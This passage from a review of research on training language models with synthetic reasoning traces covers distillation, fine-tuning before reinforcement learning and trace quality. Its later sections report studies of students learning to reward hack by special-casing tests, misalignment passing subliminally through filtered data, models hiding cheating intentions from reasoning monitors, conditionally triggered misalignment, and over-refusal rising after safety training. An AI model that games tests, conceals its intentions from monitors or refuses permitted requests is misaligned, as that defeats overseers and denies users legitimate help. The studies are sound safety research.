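| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates, by extrapolation rather than an actual training run, that reaching 70% with more saved traces would have taken 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the traces already existed, and 30 times as much if a teacher had to write them. The comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so they don't show that a developer could do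 without reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered responses. This should have left the model unchanged, but it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch changes the model slightly, so the saved responses no longer match what it would write. The same drift could affect RFT. On-policy distillation avoids it by sampling new responses at every step. According to LMSYS (2026), Miles, a software framework for training models, had on-policy distillation built in by July 2026.

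### Traces before and after reinforcement learning

GRPO can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for fine-tuning first: reinforcement learning might raise a model's success rate on a set of problems from 10% to 80%, but a model that solves none of them produces nothing to reward. Synthetic traces therefore prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in a stage that developers often call a cold start.

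The Chinese company Meituan describes this stage in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a 560-billion-parameter model built to use tools. The team mainly aimed to prepare the model to explore rather than to raise its test scores immediately. They judged the starting model by its ability on the tasks planned for reinforcement learning and by the variety of its reasoning, which people assessed by reading samples.

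For general reasoning, the researchers selected 210,000 examples from a much larger collection, aiming for broad coverage and passages that were hard for the model to predict. They scored each trace by its least predictable stretch of 512 tokens, because an average over a long trace hides the difficult parts. Models trained on this selection did better on several reasoning tests than models trained on the whole collection. For web search, the researchers kept only traces in which the model checked every condition in the question, to exclude lucky guesses. For other tool use, they kept failed tool calls in the text but left them out of the loss, so that the model could use the mistakes as context without being trained to produce them.

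Reinforcement learning can also supply data for imitation. Meituan reused attempts from later reinforcement learning as new search traces, much as DeepSeek had used a partly trained R1 to write most of its reasoning data. A model finds ways of solving problems during reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on its successful attempts teaches them to another model.

### Does the quality of the first traces still show?

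If reinforcement learning repairs bad habits, developers could spend less on checking the traces that come before it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They inserted realistic mistakes into between 10% and 100% of the training solutions, fine-tuned the model on each of 361 versions, and then applied GRPO with correct answer keys. The scores are pass@2:

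| Fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Every solution corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| None | – | 35.0% |

Even the worst of the 361 versions finished only 1.8 points below the model that started from correct solutions. The model needed some fine-tuning before GRPO, but the solutions used for it did not have to be correct. Eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to a final score of 69.3%, compared with only 60.9% for eight with correct sums. There is no obvious reason for wrong sums to work better, so differences of this size may be due in large part to chance.

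Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Their setting favours that conclusion, since the problems are easy, the traces are short and GRPO ran for 40,000 steps. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* found a similar effect on a task whose solutions follow a fixed pattern. Making a quarter of the training rationales wrong lowered the score by about 2 points before reinforcement learning and 0.2 points after it.

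Other properties of the first traces do affect the final model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model that had trained on dead ends kept a lead of 2 to 4 points after reinforcement learning. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Llama model was much better at writing diagrams of business processes in a strict format when it was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning than when it wasn't.

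Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, offer the broadest evidence, from hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama models, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Two common ways of raising the first score could lower the second:

- Training on the shortest traces gave one model a better score after fine-tuning than random traces did, but a clearly worse one after reinforcement learning.
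- Training for eight passes through the data instead of two had the same effect.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors: the model's loss on reasoning traces it has not trained on, which rises when the model has memorised its training data, and pass@k for a large k. GRPO needs at least one success in a group of attempts, so a model that occasionally solves each of many problems can be a better starting point than one that always solves only a few.

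Variety in the first traces should help with this. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) examines how different solutions to the same problems affect later exploration. Gurung and colleagues obtained higher pass@64 with strategically diverse traces, a gain that reinforcement learning could build on. A developer who fine-tunes a model only to prepare it for reinforcement learning should therefore choose the dataset with the highest pass@k, even if another scores higher on single attempts.

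## What students pick up that an answer check does not measure

An accuracy test, like an answer check, scores only final answers, so a student's score can rise while its written reasoning gets worse. The student can also pick up habits that no mathematics test would reveal.

### More right answers and more wrong steps

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a student's reasoning before and after distillation in medicine. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode off, wrote two traces for each of 10,178 medical licensing questions. The team kept traces that ended in the correct option. When the teacher couldn't produce enough correct traces, the team gave it the answer first, as they did for 4.3% of the final set.

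On 1,273 new questions, the accuracy of the student, Qwen3-8B, rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote among 64 answers. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

To check the reasoning, the team split one trace per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the step, and was told to ignore tone and label the step correct, wrong or uncertain. A single false claim made a step wrong. The error rates exclude uncertain steps.

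| Questions | Wrong steps before training | Wrong steps after training | Average increase per question (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 16.1 points (14.5 to 17.7) |
| 784 that both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | 12.1 points (10.2 to 14.1) |
| 207 that both answered incorrectly | 49.4% | 74.8% | 24.2 points (20.6 to 27.8) |

The two percentages pool all steps, so questions with longer traces count for more. The last column is the average of the per-question differences, so it doesn't equal the gap between the two percentages. The intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the judge's mistakes.

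The exact rates depend on the judge. GLM-4-32B, which left most steps unlabelled, flagged 9.7% before training and 17.3% after. But the rate rose with every judge, and two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them each found a rise of about 13 points.

The judge flagged 17.3% of the steps in the teacher's traces on the test questions, a smaller share than in the student's traces even before training, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right. Picking the right option takes less knowledge. Of the 159 questions that the majority vote newly got right, 123 already had the correct option in second place.

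This also explains why filtering by answer doesn't remove the effect. Almost all the training traces had passed such a filter without the teacher seeing the answer. On a subset of 500 questions, leaving out the traces the teacher wrote with the answer in view reduced the increase from 16.0 to 11.8 points. Even removing every false step from the teacher's traces might not remove the effect, since the student makes new errors. If a developer used the trained student to generate the next dataset, an answer filter would let those errors through.

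The effect was smaller for Qwen3 students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, improved in both accuracy and reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with short explanations, wrong steps did not increase. The danger seems greatest when little can be inferred about the reasoning from the answer and the student is already good enough to write plausible steps. The traces averaged only seven to nine steps, so the results might differ for long chains of thought.

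### Honest solutions that teach cheating

Reasoning can also influence what a student does later. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used programming problems with one incorrect test among the correct ones. A program could pass every test only by including a special case for the incorrect one, which the team counted as cheating.

1. GPT-4o-mini attempted the problems with an added instruction to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases. It cheated 28% of the time.
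2. The team drew ten attempts per problem and selected honest ones, using a model as judge and then reading through a large number by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the added instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest examples.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the team left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell.

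The proposed explanation is that the student learns from the reasoning in the traces. The model mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it notices that a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considers adding a special case, then writes a correct program. The student learns to think about special cases without seeing the instruction that prompted those thoughts. Answer-conditioned traces create a similar mismatch between the prompt used to generate a trace and the prompt used in training.

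The team trained other OpenAI models on the same data to check whether the cause was a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so the visible content of the traces seems to matter.

Training on the programs alone, or on rewritten reasoning, would be a stronger test. The experiment used only 146 examples and one type of task, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner think the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

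### Traits that pass through filtered data

A careful reader could have found the suspicious passages in the cheating experiment, but *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, 2025) describes students picking up a teacher's traits from data that shows no sign of them. A teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls. The researchers also used misaligned teachers, models that behave harmfully in ways their developers did not intend. Students trained on reasoning traces from such a teacher became misaligned too, although the researchers had filtered out signs of misalignment. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

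Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment can transfer from teacher to student, using open models. They made the teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. They then had a student that started from the same ordinary model learn from this teacher on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned on other topics as well.

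The transfer was stronger with on-policy distillation, which leaves no teacher-written text to filter. In further tests, the prompts affected how much misalignment the student acquired, and the teacher determined where it showed up most. Learning from an aligned teacher removed the misalignment.

Students can also pick up a trait from the wording of ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it.

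One explanation concerns gradients. A small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the distillation loss changes the loss on the trait by about

$$-\eta\; \nabla L_{\text{trait}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{distil}}.$$

If the gradient for imitating the teacher's outputs points partly in the same direction as the gradient for the trait, learning to imitate those outputs also teaches the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this on a handwritten-digit task. The alignment was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and it helped cause the trait to transfer. A mitigation that reduced the alignment did not stop the student from acquiring the trait.

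In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The same idea has a different direction in another model, which would explain why the teacher and student have to share a starting point.

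But the effect may be fragile. Many of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank controls how many weights are added. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a student named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. Removing the system prompt that the student had seen in training lowered the rank 32 figure to 12.9%.

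Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But both papers mainly studied preferences passed on through numbers, not misalignment through reasoning traces. Nief and colleagues couldn't explain the strong results that Cloud and others got with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A developer can avoid much of the risk by choosing a teacher from another model family, but not in self-training, where the teacher and student always start from the same model.

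### Reading traces to oversee a model

Some developers read a model's traces, or have another model read them, to catch bad intentions before the model acts on them. The medical audit shows that traces can mislead readers about facts. After training, the student wrote smoother prose and used cautious words about as often as before, so readers could not tell from its style that it was making more errors.

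More encouragingly, the audit found that the trained student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64 before writing any reasoning, down from 0.75 for the original model. Its traces were therefore not merely justifications for answers it had already chosen.

Further training can make reasoning models stop writing complete traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that had explanations but no separate traces. The models soon wrote far fewer complete traces, though many of their answers remained plausible. Many more traces survived when the missing reasoning was left out of the loss, so that training didn't reward the models for skipping it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar collapse in DeepSeek's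 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. After training on ordinary instruction data, the model completed its reasoning in at most 50 of 676 answers.

An answer filter keeps suspicious traces if they end correctly, so a model gains little by hiding its intentions. A filter on the content of the reasoning could reject every trace in which the model considers cheating, which might favor traces that hide the intention to cheat. Mild content filters are already in use. DeepSeek, for example, removed traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs, which made the remaining reasoning easier to read but did not test whether it was true.

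A stricter content filter might have prevented the harm in the cheating experiment. In the comments on the post about it, Azarbal suggested choosing attempts that don't mention the tests. She predicted that halving such mentions would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

Such a filter might reward traces for looking acceptable. The evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning, where Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and others reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning can learn to hide its intentions and continue cheating.

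Applying that finding to filtered fine-tuning is an extrapolation. A single round of filtering only selects from traces the teacher already writes. But repeatedly filtering a model's own traces acts much like a reward, as the link between filtering and policy gradients implies. Traces that conceal a bad intention would then pass more often than traces that state it. It may be safer to keep a separate monitor that plays no part in choosing the training data.

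### Safety after training on reasoning traces

Reasoning data can weaken a model's safety training even when none of the data is harmful. Guha and colleagues tested their models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 250 harmless requests from XSTest that look harmful. The first row of figures shows the share of replies that GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness score.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before reasoning training | OpenThinker-7B | OpenThinker2-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
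|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 14.5% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 55.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

The rate of harmful replies nearly quadrupled between the original model and OpenThinker3, which had no safety examples in its training data. OpenThinker's first dataset was filtered for correct answers and its last was not, but the questions, teacher and size also changed. The table therefore can't show whether filtering affects safety.

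*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also reports that models distilled for reasoning systematically become less safe. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model complied with 44% of the harmful requests in one test. Screening the data for dangerous content would probably not help much. A keyword search of 10,000 distilled examples used in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) flagged only 1.5%, nearly all because of the word "ricin" in science questions.

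Answer filtering may still have a safety benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of several subjects, including mathematics. But those answers were deliberately wrong, and failed attempts at a correct answer may not have the same effect. The experiments in which incorrect traces were nearly as useful as correct ones measured accuracy, so they don't show whether training on such traces causes misalignment.

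### Remedies and their side effects

The most direct remedy is to add examples of safe reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had the model generate these examples itself and found that the refusals need to include reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from refusals but kept it in harmless examples, Qwen3-4B gave more harmful responses and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

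Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1. With either method, the model was fully safe on the simplest test, which stated the harmful request directly, but less reliably safe when it had to piece the request together from fragments.

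Training on a stronger model's safety reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined seven teachers and six students and found that the students still showed unsafe behaviour after this training. It attributes this behaviour to the models the students started from.

Another approach changes the prompts instead of the traces. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then omit it at test time. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They report that this also reduces subliminal transmission. This is nearly the reverse of the cheating experiment, where removing such an instruction before training made cheating more common. Azarbal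 has since worked on a related method that generates responses under prompts discouraging bad behaviour, then trains on them with more permissive prompts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation can hide a problem instead of removing it. Models that looked safe in standard tests misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or including reasoning traces reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

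Diluting bad data with good data had a similar weakness. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful replies, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. Asking it to format its answers as Python strings raised the rate to 25.0%. Safety tests of a distilled model should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data, which for most reasoning models means mathematics and programming problems.
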